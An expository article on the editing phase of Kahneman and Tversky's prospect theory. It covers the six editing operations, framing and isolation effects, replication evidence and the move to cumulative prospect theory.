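# The editing phase of prospect theory

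## The two phases of choice and the six editing operations

Prospect theory is a theory of choice under risk that describes how people choose between gambles with stated odds, rather than how they ought to choose. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect Theory* as an alternative to expected utility theory, which economists at the time used both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of behaviour. The best-known parts of prospect theory are two curves, one for the value of gains and losses and one for the weight of probabilities. Both curves apply to gambles that the decision maker has already reworked. Kahneman and Tversky called this reworking the editing phase and described six operations within it.

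Prospect theory represents a gamble as a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The prospect (x, p; y, q) pays x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing. The notation omits zero outcomes, so (4,000, .80) is an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing, while (3,000) is 3,000 for certain. A branch is an outcome-probability pair as displayed to the chooser.

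Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Daniel Bernoulli proposed this rule in 1738, but modern economists adopted it only after von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from a few axioms about preference in 1947 (Starmer, 2000, *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*). In the usual economic version, the outcomes are final states of wealth, so a win of 1,000 counts as "what I own plus 1,000".

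Kahneman and Tversky put hypothetical choices to students and university faculty and found patterns that no utility function can produce. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and a median family then took home about 3,000 a month. Of 95 respondents, 80 per cent preferred a sure 3,000 to a .80 chance of 4,000, yet 65 per cent of the same group preferred a .20 chance of 4,000 to a .25 chance of 3,000. If u(0) = 0, the first preference implies that u(3,000) is more than four fifths of u(4,000), while the second implies that it is less than four fifths.

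The 1979 theory splits the act of choosing into two phases. In the editing phase the decision maker reorganises the offered prospects, usually into something simpler. In the evaluation phase each edited prospect gets a value, and the decision maker picks the highest. For prospects with at most two non-zero outcomes, the basic equation of the evaluation phase is

V(x, p; y, q) = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

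Here v is the value function, which gives the subjective value of a gain or loss relative to a neutral reference point, where v(0) = 0. It flattens out as gains or losses grow (concave for gains, convex for losses), and it is steeper for losses, which is why most people dislike an even bet to win or lose the same sum. The weighting function π turns a stated probability into a decision weight, with π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. It overweights small probabilities and underweights larger ones, and the weights of p and 1 − p generally sum to less than one. A slightly different equation covers prospects whose outcomes are all gains or all losses, because editing first separates out the part that is certain.

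The equation can accommodate the pair of choices that violates expected utility theory if v(3,000)/v(4,000) is above π(.80) and below π(.20)/π(.25), which is possible when π is curved.

### The operations

Coding, combination and segregation each work on one prospect at a time. In coding, the decision maker reads each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. This is usually what the person currently owns, but the wording of the problem and the person's expectations can shift it. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an unexpected tax deduction from a monthly pay cheque feels like a loss rather than a smaller gain. Combination adds the probabilities of identical outcomes, so (200, .25; 200, .25) becomes (200, .50). Segregation separates the certain part of a prospect from the risky part. Someone facing (300, .80; 200, .20) will get at least 200, so the prospect becomes a sure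 gain of 200 and the gamble (100, .80). With losses, (−400, .40; −100, .60) becomes a sure loss of 100 and the gamble (−300, .40).

Cancellation applies to two or more prospects together and discards what they share. Kahneman and Tversky's example is the choice between (200, .20; 100, .50; −50, .30) and (200, .20; 150, .50; −100, .30). Both contain the branch (200, .20), and removing it leaves a choice between (100, .50; −50, .30) and (150, .50; −100, .30). The shared part can also be a bonus that comes with either option, or a first stage common to both.

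Detecting dominance also involves comparing prospects. One prospect stochastically dominates another if its chance of yielding at least a given amount is never lower and, for some amount, is higher. It is enough to compare these chances at the amounts that appear in either prospect. A 50 per cent chance of 100 dominates both a 40 per cent chance of 100 and a 50 per cent chance of 90. In the 1979 theory, people scan the offered prospects for dominated options and discard them without evaluating them.

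### Simplification

The 1979 paper gives only a few lines to the remaining operation, simplification, which causes more trouble than this short treatment suggests. People simplify by rounding, so Kahneman and Tversky expect someone offered (101, .49) to treat it as an even chance of winning 100. They add that a particularly important form of simplification is discarding extremely unlikely outcomes.

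As evidence they cited an earlier experiment on transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, built five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in steps of 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell in steps of 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00. The expected value rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each gamble was shown on a card, with the prize in figures and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, which made the 25-cent differences easy to see but the 1/24 differences hard to see. Tversky guessed that some people would ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but would take the chance of winning into account when comparing the first gamble with the last.

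Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern and invited the eight who showed it to five weekly sessions, in which each pair came up 20 times in total. Six of the eight chose intransitively. One of them took the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of the trials for every neighbouring pair, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15 per cent of the time. Another said afterwards that he went by the payoff when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart, and that he was not sure whether this could make his choices intransitive. Tversky thought the habit was common outside the laboratory too. In his example, a car buyer accepts one accessory after another because each adds a negligible amount to a price of $2,089, then balks at the total of $2,593.

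Rounding of the (101, .49) kind cannot by itself explain these cycles. If a person rounded each gamble on its own, in the same way every time, each would have one fixed value, and fixed values always produce a transitive order. The cycle appears only if the rounding depends on the other gamble in the pair, so that 7/24 and 8/24 count as equal when compared but 7/24 and 11/24 do not. Kahneman and Tversky describe here a simplification that eliminates small differences between prospects, and they accept that people may edit the same prospect differently depending on the prospects it appears with. So simplification sometimes applies to a single prospect, like coding and combination, and sometimes to prospects considered together, like cancellation.

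Early replications agreed with Tversky's 1969 result, but later research cast doubt on it, according to Ranyard and Taylor in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, report that recent attempts did not reproduce the pattern, and they point out that a person who moved between several transitive orders could have generated data like Tversky's. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), which reviews his data and more than 20 other studies, concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitive choice is lacking. These findings do not show that people do not round, but they remove much of the support that Kahneman and Tversky offered for the claim that they do.

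Discarding unlikely outcomes can reverse the choices that π implies for small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between (5,000, .001), which resembles a lottery ticket, and its expected value, (5). The ticket was chosen by 72 per cent. Under the value equation, their choice implies that π(.001)v(5,000) > v(5), and since v is concave for gains, π(.001) must be larger than .001. With losses, 83 per cent preferred to lose 5 for certain rather than run a .001 risk of losing 5,000, much as people buy insurance, which points to the same overweighting. But a person who simplifies by dropping a one-in-a-thousand chance would see the ticket as worthless and take the 5. The same person would leave the small risk of a large loss uninsured. Kahneman and Tversky knew of evidence that people sometimes ignore small probabilities of disaster in this way.

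A rare event can therefore carry too much weight or none. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that there may be a smallest weight a person can give an event without ignoring it, so that π would jump at zero instead of rising smoothly. Near certainty, people either treat a very high probability as certain or exaggerate its difference from certainty. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the exaggeration with Zeckhauser's thought experiment about a forced game of Russian roulette. Most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, though both purchases cut the risk of death by one sixth. Kahneman and Tversky write that π "is not well-behaved near the end-points", and Starmer describes the function as undefined there. The theory doesn't specify when a person will ignore a small probability and when they will overweight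 it.

### The order of operations

Kahneman and Tversky assume that people carry out the editing operations whenever they can. They also note that one operation can make another possible or prevent it. Their example is a choice between (500, .20; 101, .49) and (500, .15; 99, .51). The first prospect has a better chance of 500 and a larger second prize, but a slightly lower chance of that second prize, .49 against .51. If the decision maker rounds both second branches to (100, .50), this disadvantage disappears and the first prospect "will appear to dominate" the second.

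The wording suggests an illusion, but the dominance is real, and it was there before any rounding:

| Chance of winning at least | (500, .20; 101, .49) | (500, .15; 99, .51) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | .20 | .15 |
| 101 | .69 | .15 |
| 99 | .69 | .66 |

Rounding only makes the dominance easy to see. The order of operations does not change the choice here either. If the decision maker looks for dominance first, misses it, and rounds afterwards, both prospects enter evaluation with the same second branch. The prospect with the .20 chance of 500 still gets the higher value, because π rises with p.

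However, it is easy to construct a pair of prospects for which the order of these operations determines the choice. One example is (100, .10; 100, .10) against (100, .10; 150, .04). A person who cancels first removes the shared branch (100, .10) from both and compares (100, .10) with (150, .04). A person who combines first turns (100, .10; 100, .10) into (100, .20), which leaves no shared branch to cancel. Suppose that v(100) = 100 and v(150) = 140, and that the decision weights for probabilities of .04, .10 and .20 are .10, .16 and .25. These numbers are invented but have the shape the theory requires. After cancelling, the values are 16 and 14, so the person chooses (100, .10; 100, .10). After combining, they are 25 and 30, so the person chooses (100, .10; 150, .04).

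This is why critics complain that the theory is hard to test. Starmer, citing work by Stevenson, Busemeyer and Naylor from 1991, notes that the outcome of editing can depend on details the theory leaves open, including the order of operations. Whichever of those two prospects a person picks, a defender can name an order that leads to it, so neither choice counts as evidence against the theory. Kahneman and Tversky also do not say how coarsely people round, and, as Birnbaum and colleagues observe, they did not list the conditions under which dominance is apparent. If the prospects are shown with enough branches, a theorist who can choose how they are edited after seeing the data can fit nearly any result.

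Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the final form of the prospects could depend on the order of the editing operations, and that this order probably varies with the set of options and the format of the display. They left a detailed study of the problem outside the scope of the paper and considered only choices where either nothing is left to edit or the edited form is not in doubt.

That is a fair answer for much of Kahneman and Tversky's own evidence. The prospects (3,000) and (4,000, .80) have one branch each and no branch in common, and the numbers are already round. There is nothing to edit, so the theory makes a prediction that could prove false. Given the properties Kahneman and Tversky ascribe to π, nobody who prefers (4,000, .80) to (3,000) should also prefer (3,000, .25) to (4,000, .20). The charge that the theory can fit almost any choice is therefore too strong in general, and the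 case for a curved π does not depend on the order of editing.

This restriction means that the theory makes no definite prediction for most prospects with several branches, where there would be the most to edit. Researchers must also judge for themselves which problems count as unambiguous. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) presented the revised theory thirteen years later and still wrote that no formal theory of framing, their new name for the first phase, was available. Even some of the simplest problems of 1979 do not clearly meet the restriction. A .001 chance of 5,000 is a single branch with nothing to combine or cancel, but editing could either keep the chance or discard it.

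## Coding, segregation and cancellation: how editing produces framing and isolation effects

A shift in the reference point can change how people code the outcomes and so reverse their choice, even when every payoff stays the same. Because of the shape of the value function, people tend to take the sure thing when they see the outcomes as gains and to gamble when they see them as losses.

Kahneman and Tversky gave two problems to separate groups. In Problem 11, 70 people imagined that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and then chose between a 50 per cent chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure gain of 500. In Problem 12, 68 people imagined that they had received 2,000, and then chose between a 50 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. In both problems, the sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer than before the bonus, and the gamble gives an even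 chance of being 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Yet 84 per cent took the sure option in Problem 11, and 69 per cent took the gamble in Problem 12. This is a framing effect, a change of preference caused by a different description of the same options.

Two editing operations, cancellation and coding, produce the opposite preferences in Problems 11 and 12. People first cancel the bonus, because it comes with both options. They then code what is left as gains in Problem 11 and as losses in Problem 12. Since v is concave for gains, v(500) is more than half of v(1,000), and since π(.50) is below .50, the sure 500 has the higher value. Since v is convex for losses, a sure loss of 500 hurts more than half as much as a loss of 1,000, and with π(.50) again below .50, the gamble looks better.

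In 2019, researchers in 19 countries gave 4,098 people Problems 11 and 12 and 15 others from the 1979 paper. Everyone answered all 17 problems in random order, with hypothetical payoffs scaled to local incomes. The difference in choices between Problems 11 and 12 appeared in every country, even though the same people answered both this time.

### What moves the reference point

The unexpected tax deduction is one case in which expectations set the reference point. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, an entrepreneur who is doing better than competitors in a slump may see a small loss as a gain. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, they added that comparison with other people can also set the reference point. An employee who gets a smaller raise than everyone else in the office can experience the raise as a loss.

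A loss that a person has not yet accepted can also affect how they code a choice. Suppose someone has lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now have either 1,000 for certain or an even chance of 2,000. Both options are gains relative to current assets. But if the person still measures outcomes from their position before the loss, the choice is between (−1,000) and (−2,000, .50), and the gamble becomes attractive because it offers a chance to break even.

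Kahneman and Tversky proved a general version of this. Take a gamble (x, p; −y, 1 − p) that is only just acceptable, so that π(p)v(x) + π(1 − p)v(−y) = 0. Now suppose the person still carries an unaccepted loss z, smaller than x. Declining the gamble has the value v(−z), and accepting it has the value

π(p)v(x − z) + π(1 − p)v(−y − z)

Because v flattens out in both directions, v(x − z) is greater than v(x) − v(z), and v(−y − z) is greater than v(−y) + v(−z). Since the original gamble was worth zero, the value of accepting it after the loss exceeds −π(p)v(z) + π(1 − p)v(−z). Losses count for more than equal gains, so −v(z) is greater than v(−z), and accepting is worth more than [π(p) + π(1 − p)]v(−z). The two weights sum to less than one and v(−z) is negative, so this amount is greater than v(−z), the value of declining, and a person who was indifferent to the gamble before the loss now accepts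 it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, applied the idea to a bettor who has lost $140 by the last race and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1. They cited as evidence the finding that long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. This finding fits the idea, although people still betting at the end of the day may differ from those who bet at the start.

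The business example is hard to reconcile with Problem 12. The 2,000 already lost is common to both options, just as the 2,000 bonus is, so cancellation should remove it too. Kahneman and Tversky say that the loss still counts because the person has not adapted to it. But one could equally say that people adapt to the bonus at once, which would raise their reference point by 2,000 and leave nothing to cancel. Cancellation and immediate adaptation give the same predictions for Problems 11 and 12, and the theory has no rule for when people ignore a shared amount.

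Wording can move the reference point too. Kahneman and Tversky report an experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which 80 per cent of people preferred a 25 per cent chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50. When the $50 was presented as the price of insurance against the same risk, only 35 per cent refused to pay it. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people see an insurance premium as a cost, and that costs are less unpleasant than losses. This is plausible, but the 1979 paper defines coding only in terms of gains and losses, and by that definition the premium is a loss.

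### The disease problem

In the best-known example of a framing effect, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read that under programme C 400 people would die, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Programmes A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. In the first group 72 per cent chose the certain programme, A, but in the second 78 per cent chose the gamble, D.

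On the coding account, the two wordings set different reference points. Describing outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at all 600 people dying, so 200 survivors are a gain, while describing them as deaths sets it at nobody dying, so 400 deaths are a loss. Kahneman and Tversky found the reversal even when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. When they pointed out the conflict, people were puzzled, but after rereading the problems they still wanted the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other.

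The theory does not explain why these words set these reference points. Both versions begin with the same 600 expected deaths, and the theory allows a reader of the "die" version to count from there and see 400 deaths as 200 people rescued. It also makes no prediction for a programme described as "200 people will live and 400 will die". Coding explains the reversal given the reference points, but the reversal is a large part of the evidence for where those points are.

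The incomplete wording could also produce the same pattern without any coding. Programme A mentions the 200 people who live but not the other 400, while programme C mentions the 400 who die but not the other 200. Someone who read these numbers as minimums would think A better than it is and C worse. Problems 11 and 12 are less open to this reading because they state every amount in full.

### Segregation

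The options in the problems so far are either certain or include a chance of no change. When every outcome of a prospect is a gain, Kahneman and Tversky use the separate equation that segregation requires. Let x be the larger gain and y the smaller, with p + q = 1. The person will get at least y, and since that much is certain, its value v(y) needs no decision weight. The only uncertainty is whether y turns into x. This would add v(x) − v(y), and it happens with probability p, so

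V(x, p; y, q) = v(y) + π(p)[v(x) − v(y)]

The same equation holds when both outcomes are losses, with y as the smaller loss. For the paper's example with two gains, (400, .25; 100, .75), it gives v(100) + π(.25)[v(400) − v(100)].

The right-hand side equals π(p)v(x) + [1 − π(p)]v(y), which is the basic equation with 1 − π(p) in place of π(q). The two equations agree if the weights of p and q sum to one, and otherwise they differ by [1 − π(p) − π(q)]v(y). For example, consider a prospect that pays 400 with probability .25 and 100 with probability .75. If, for illustration, v(100) = 100, v(400) = 320, π(.25) = .25 and π(.75) = .60, then segregation gives 100 + .25 × 220 = 155, and the basic equation gives 80 + 60 = 140. With losses, segregation makes the prospect look worse instead.

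Segregation prevents the absurd result of valuing a prospect below the amount it guarantees. The prospect (101, .50; 100, .50) pays at least 100. If π(.50) = .45 and value is roughly proportional to money over this range, the basic equation makes the prospect worth about 90, less than a sure 100. Segregation makes it worth slightly more than 100.

The editing phase is supposed to split (300, .80; 200, .20) into a sure 200 and the gamble (100, .80), which suggests a value of v(200) + π(.80)v(100). The equation instead gives v(200) + π(.80)[v(300) − v(200)], which is smaller because v is concave. So segregation removes the decision weight from the sure part but leaves the reference point where it was. Cancelling the bonus in Problem 11 moves the reference point, so people value the remaining 500 as v(500) rather than as v(1,500) − v(1,000).

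If people added the bonus to the outcomes instead of cancelling it, Problems 11 and 12 would both become a choice between 1,500 for certain and (2,000, .50; 1,000, .50). By the segregation equation, the gamble is worth v(1,000) + π(.50)[v(2,000) − v(1,000)]. If v is concave and π(.50) is below .50, this is less than v(1,500), so people should take the sure option in both problems. If the theory is right about v and π, the 69 per cent who gambled in Problem 12 cannot have edited the problem this way.

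### Cancelling a stage of a game

Cancellation can also change how people perceive probabilities. As background, most respondents chose (3,000) over (4,000, .80) in Problem 3 but (4,000, .20) over (3,000, .25) in Problem 4, which violates expected utility theory. Both chances of winning in Problem 4 are a quarter of those in Problem 3. Kahneman and Tversky called the switch the certainty effect, because the reduction lowers the appeal of a certain outcome more than that of a merely probable one. The effect also occurs with non-monetary outcomes. Of 72 people, 78 per cent preferred a certain one-week tour of England to an even chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances were 10 per cent for the shorter tour and 5 per cent for the longer one, 67 per cent preferred the longer one.

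Problem 10 presents the odds of Problem 4 as a two-stage game. The game has a .75 chance of ending at the first stage with nothing and a .25 chance of reaching the second stage, which offers a choice between an .80 chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000. The player must choose before the game starts. Overall, the options are a .20 chance of 4,000 and a .25 chance of 3,000, as in Problem 4. But 78 per cent of 141 people chose the 3,000 option, almost the same share as in Problem 3. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people had ignored the first stage because both options share it. This is their main example of the isolation effect, in which people disregard what the options have in common and so choose inconsistently.

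Tversky and Kahneman repeated the test with prizes of $30 and $45. Three groups of about 80 people each answered one version, and one participant in ten, selected in advance, played for real money.

| Version | Chose the smaller prize, 1979 (hypothetical) | Chose the smaller prize, 1981 (some real payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage on its own | 80% | 78% |
| Two-stage game | 78% | 74% |
| Final odds stated directly | 35% | 42% |

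They also gave all three versions, without payment, to another 205 people. Over three quarters made the same choice in the second stage alone as in the two-stage game, but fewer than half made the same choice in the two-stage game as when given the final odds. Of those who switched between the two-stage game and the final odds, 83 went from the $30 option to the $45 option and 21 went the other way. The effect is a clear tendency in a group, but only 65 of the 205 people, about a third, showed the full predicted pattern, and 52 chose $45 every time.

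The 19-country replication included Problems 3, 4 and 10. The difference between Problems 4 and 10 appeared in every country, but the reversal of majorities was not replicated. In Problem 4 people split almost evenly, with 51 per cent choosing the 4,000 option, compared with 65 per cent in 1979. The replication's wording, which asked what people would choose "in the second level", may have encouraged them to think past the first.

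The 1979 paper uses "cancellation" for removing either a shared stage or a shared branch, but the two operations differ. The options in Problem 10 share the branch (0, .75). Removing it leaves (3,000, .25) and (4,000, .20; 0, .05), which is the choice in Problem 4 because a zero outcome has no value. To reach Problem 3, a person must also divide the remaining probabilities by .25, so that .25 becomes certainty and .20 becomes .80. Cancelling a shared branch doesn't include this step; in the earlier example of removing (200, .20) from two prospects, the other branches kept their probabilities of .50 and .30.

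Tversky and Kahneman later proposed that the rescaling occurs when two conditions hold: the shared event gives the same result whatever people choose, and the problem states the other probabilities on the assumption that the event does not occur. People then evaluate the problem as if the event had not happened. Problem 10 meets both conditions and Problem 4 does not. Tversky and Kahneman called the outcome the pseudocertainty effect, since people treat the 3,000 as certain when it depends on reaching the second stage. They also cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from .20 to .10. People found the vaccine more attractive if it worked fully against one of two equally likely virus strains than if it worked in half of all cases.

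### Ignoring the first stage or failing to multiply

Perhaps people just fail to multiply .25 by .80, rather than discarding the first stage. They would then use the stated figures, "3,000 for certain" and "80 per cent", and make the same choice as in Problem 3. The results above fit this explanation as well as they fit cancellation. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the way people reduce compound prospects to simpler ones had yet to be investigated.

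Researchers can separate the explanations by doing the multiplication for people. In *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, Schmidt and Seidl (2014) gave 162 students in Kiel one choice each between options paying €3 and €4, with numbered marbles determining the real payments. Three versions copied Problems 3, 4 and 10. A fourth gave the final odds on a single draw but kept the two ways of winning nothing apart. In its €4 option, marbles 1 to 20 paid €4, while marbles 21 to 25 and marbles 26 to 100 were listed separately as paying nothing. If people choose €3 in the two-stage game only because they cannot work out the .20 chance of winning €4, this version should produce the same choices as Problem 4. Instead, choices matched those in the two-stage game. They changed when Schmidt and Seidl merged the losing marbles into a single group, 21 to 100.

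This counts against the multiplication explanation, but not decisively, because an experiment with about 40 students per version could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result also doesn't establish that people cancelled anything. They may have set marbles 26 to 100 aside as common to both options, or the additional way of winning nothing may have made the €4 option look worse. The second possibility would fit other evidence that people often leave shared branches in place. A better test would use first stages with different odds for the two options. There would then be no shared stage to cancel, but people who don't multiply would still make mistakes.

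Kahneman and Tversky noted that in the two-stage game, anyone who would fail to win the 3,000 would also fail to win the 4,000. In Problem 4 the two outcomes are independent, and this difference might explain why people chose differently. But in their version of Problem 4, Schmidt and Seidl used one marble to determine the outcome of both options, which links them in the same way, and the certainty effect still appeared.

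If people really discard the first stage, it should not matter whether they commit to a choice before it or choose after surviving it. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested this with real payments and found that the timing affected people's choices. According to Schmidt and Seidl, they raised the possibility that committing in advance may tempt people to take more risk. Problem 10 requires this kind of commitment, so the result suggests that people do not disregard the first stage completely.

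People seem to disregard a risk once they have survived it. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) offered participants a real choice between £8 for certain and a .80 chance of £14. Some chose straight away. Others first had to get through a stage that they had a .25 chance of surviving, either by picking one square on a screen where six of the eight squares ended the game, or by picking six squares in succession where only one of the eight did. The experiment found no evidence that this history affected the choice.

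In many experiments, participants make several decisions and are paid for one chosen at random. This design depends on a similar kind of isolation. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, examined whether people treat such decisions separately. Among participants who disliked betting on unknown odds, about half did, and the rest combined the decisions into a single problem.

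## Combination and the detection of dominance, and why the 1992 theory replaced them

Coding, segregation and cancellation help to explain choices that people made in experiments. Kahneman and Tversky needed combination and the detection of dominance to stop the theory from predicting choices that hardly anyone would make. Without them, it would predict such choices because it weights each probability separately. Unless π is linear, the weight of .10 differs from twice the weight of .05, so the value of a prospect depends on how many branches it has.

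Kahneman and Tversky raised a problem for their own theory. Everyone will be indifferent between two prospects, (x, p; x, q) and (x, p′; x, q′), that pay x with the same total probability but divide it differently between two branches. If this meant that π(p) + π(q) always equalled π(p′) + π(q′), π(p) would have to equal p, and the theory would lose its curved weighting function. They replied that combination turns both prospects into (x, p + q) before evaluation.

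They considered dominance a more serious objection. Suppose that two prospects pay either x or a slightly smaller gain y, with the same total chance of winning, but the first gives x a larger share of that chance. So p is greater than p′, and p + q = p′ + q′. The first prospect dominates the second and ought to have the higher value:

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y) > π(p′)v(x) + π(q′)v(y)

As y approaches x, this requires π(p) − π(p′) to be at least as large as π(q′) − π(q). Each side is the decision weight added by the same increase in probability, starting from p′ on the left and from q on the right. Since the two starting points could be swapped, the increase must add the same weight from both, so π must be essentially a straight line. Combination cannot help because x and y are different outcomes, so the theory also needs the detection of dominance.

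### A constructed example

Realistic weights show how large the problem can be. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts, and fitted this weighting function to the results:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The median γ for gains was .61, which gives w(.05) = .1316 and w(.10) = .1863. The estimates come mainly from prospects with two outcomes, for which the 1979 and 1992 formulas agree, so it is fair to use them in the older formula too. To keep the arithmetic simple, let v(x) = x.

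| Prospect | Separate weighting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (100, .10) | .1863 × 100 | 18.63 |
| (100, .05; 100, .05) | .1316 × 100 + .1316 × 100 | 26.32 |
| (100, .05; 99, .05) | .1316 × 100 + .1316 × 99 | 26.19 |

The top two rows describe the same gamble, and combination gives both the value 18.63. The prospect in the bottom row is worse than (100, .10), since it has the same chance of paying at least 99 but only half the chance of paying 100. Yet its value is much higher, and only the detection of dominance stops a person from choosing it over (100, .10). Segregation doesn't apply here, because each prospect has a .90 chance of paying nothing.

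Combination also creates a jump in value. As the smaller prize in (100, .05; 99, .05) rises from 99 towards 100, the value climbs to almost 26.32. When the prize reaches 100, the branches merge and the value drops by more than 7, to 18.63. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, gives a visual version of this argument. He draws each branch as a column whose height is the outcome and whose width is the weight. When two columns reach the same height, they merge into one whose width differs from the sum of the old widths. If the merged column is wider than that sum, the prospect's value jumps up when the higher prize is cut to equal the lower one.

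If people round 99 up to 100 and then combine the identical outcomes, the 1979 theory can handle the prize of 99. Rounding 90 to 100 is much less plausible, and with that smaller prize the dominated prospect is still worth 25.00.

Even if people always detect dominance, adding a sure 22 to the example produces a cycle. A person choosing between (100, .05; 99, .05) and the sure 22 finds no dominance and takes the gamble, because its value, 26.19, is more than 22. The same person takes the sure 22 over (100, .10), which is valued at 18.63, but takes (100, .10) over (100, .05; 99, .05) because they see the dominance. Any sure amount between 18.63 and 26.19 produces the same cycle. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their theory permits such "indirect violations of dominance".

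The cycle arises because people can detect dominance only between prospects that are on offer. If all three options are available, the person rejects (100, .05; 99, .05) as dominated and then takes the 22. So adding (100, .10) to the choice between the other two moves the person from the gamble to the sure amount, even though they do not choose the added option.

### The critics and the reply

Starmer credits Fishburn (1978), in *On Handa's "New Theory of Cardinal Utility"*, with first noting that separate weighting violates dominance unless the weights equal the probabilities, though Wakker, writing in 1989, did not know who had made the observation first. Handa's 1977 theory weighted probabilities in this way but left amounts of money unchanged. In 1983 Machina called any theory that violates dominance in this way "unacceptable as a descriptive or analytical model of behavior". Kahneman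 and Tversky could answer that their theory prevents direct violations, as long as people notice the dominance. In 1982 Quiggin called the preference cycles that remain an "undesirable result". Starmer thinks most economists would agree with Quiggin, because they regard both transitivity and respect for dominance as basic requirements of a satisfactory theory.

But prospect theory is meant to describe choices, and people may make choices like these. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the theory's departures from expected utility theory "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", including intransitivity and violations of dominance. They expected people to correct such choices when they noticed them, and they expected the anomalies to appear where people had no opportunity to notice. Someone who sees the three pairs in the example on different days has no such opportunity. On this view,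 the cycle is one of the theory's predictions, and an economist's dislike of it is not evidence that the prediction is false.

Preference reversal gives the reply some support. In preference reversal experiments, people tend to choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, yet ask a higher price for the second bet. Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1983 that this reflects a cycle of preferences among the two bets and a sum of money. Another explanation is that people use different mental processes for pricing and choosing. Starmer concludes that both contribute. However, the 2011 review of transitivity found no unambiguous evidence of intransitive choice. A cycle in preference reversal also need not involve dominance, so only experiments with dominated prospects can settle whether people behave as the 1979 theory implies.

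The critics had a better case against the way Kahneman and Tversky introduced the two operations. The paper uses both mainly to answer objections to a nonlinear π, and none of its choice problems tests either one. They therefore look like repairs to the theory, although it's plausible that people add the probabilities of identical prizes and reject an obviously worse gamble.

Kahneman's later remarks bear on this only indirectly. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that he first took the passage about unacceptable consequences for a reluctant answer to a referee. He later wondered whether Kahneman and Tversky used it as a tactic to limit their first attack on decision theory to one issue. In 1996 Kahneman criticised the economist Charles Plott for treating rational behaviour as self-explanatory and using psychology only to explain the exceptions.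 The detection of dominance is open to a similar complaint, since Kahneman and Tversky did not explain how people recognise a dominated option. In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman described the underlying preferences he had in mind as "certainly not rational in the classic sense". Sugden reads the exchange as a retraction of the 1979 passage, but the emails were about whether policy can help people follow their true preferences, and Kahneman did not discuss editing.

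### Weighting cumulative probabilities

Quiggin showed in 1982 that a theory can have nonlinear weights without violating dominance. His method applies the weighting function to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, instead of to the probability of that outcome alone. Questions about the mathematics remained until *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) showed that a minor change to his axioms gives a correct result. Tversky and Kahneman created cumulative prospect theory in 1992 by adopting Quiggin's method and applying it separately to gains and losses, as Starmer and Sugden had done in 1989.

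For gains in rising order, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the value of a prospect is

V = d₁v(x₁) + d₂v(x₂) + … + dₙv(xₙ)

where the decision weights are

dᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ), and dₙ = w(pₙ)

In the 1992 theory, the weight of a gain is the weighting function w applied to the chance of getting at least that much, minus w applied to the chance of getting more. For losses, the theory uses the chance of doing at least as badly and the chance of doing worse, with a weighting function that may differ from the one for gains. The value of a mixed prospect is the sum of its gain part and its loss part.

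In (100, .05; 100, .05), one branch now gets the weight w(.05) = .1316 and the other gets w(.10) − w(.05) = .0547. These weights sum to .1863, so the prospect is worth 18.63, the same as (100, .10). The dominated prospect (100, .05; 99, .05) is worth 13.16 + 5.42 = 18.58, slightly less than (100, .10). A sure 22 is worth more than either, so the preference cycle no longer occurs.

This works for any pair of prospects, as a rearrangement of the formula shows. If Pᵢ is the chance of getting at least xᵢ, then

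V = w(P₁)v(x₁) + w(P₂)[v(x₂) − v(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[v(xₙ) − v(xₙ₋₁)]

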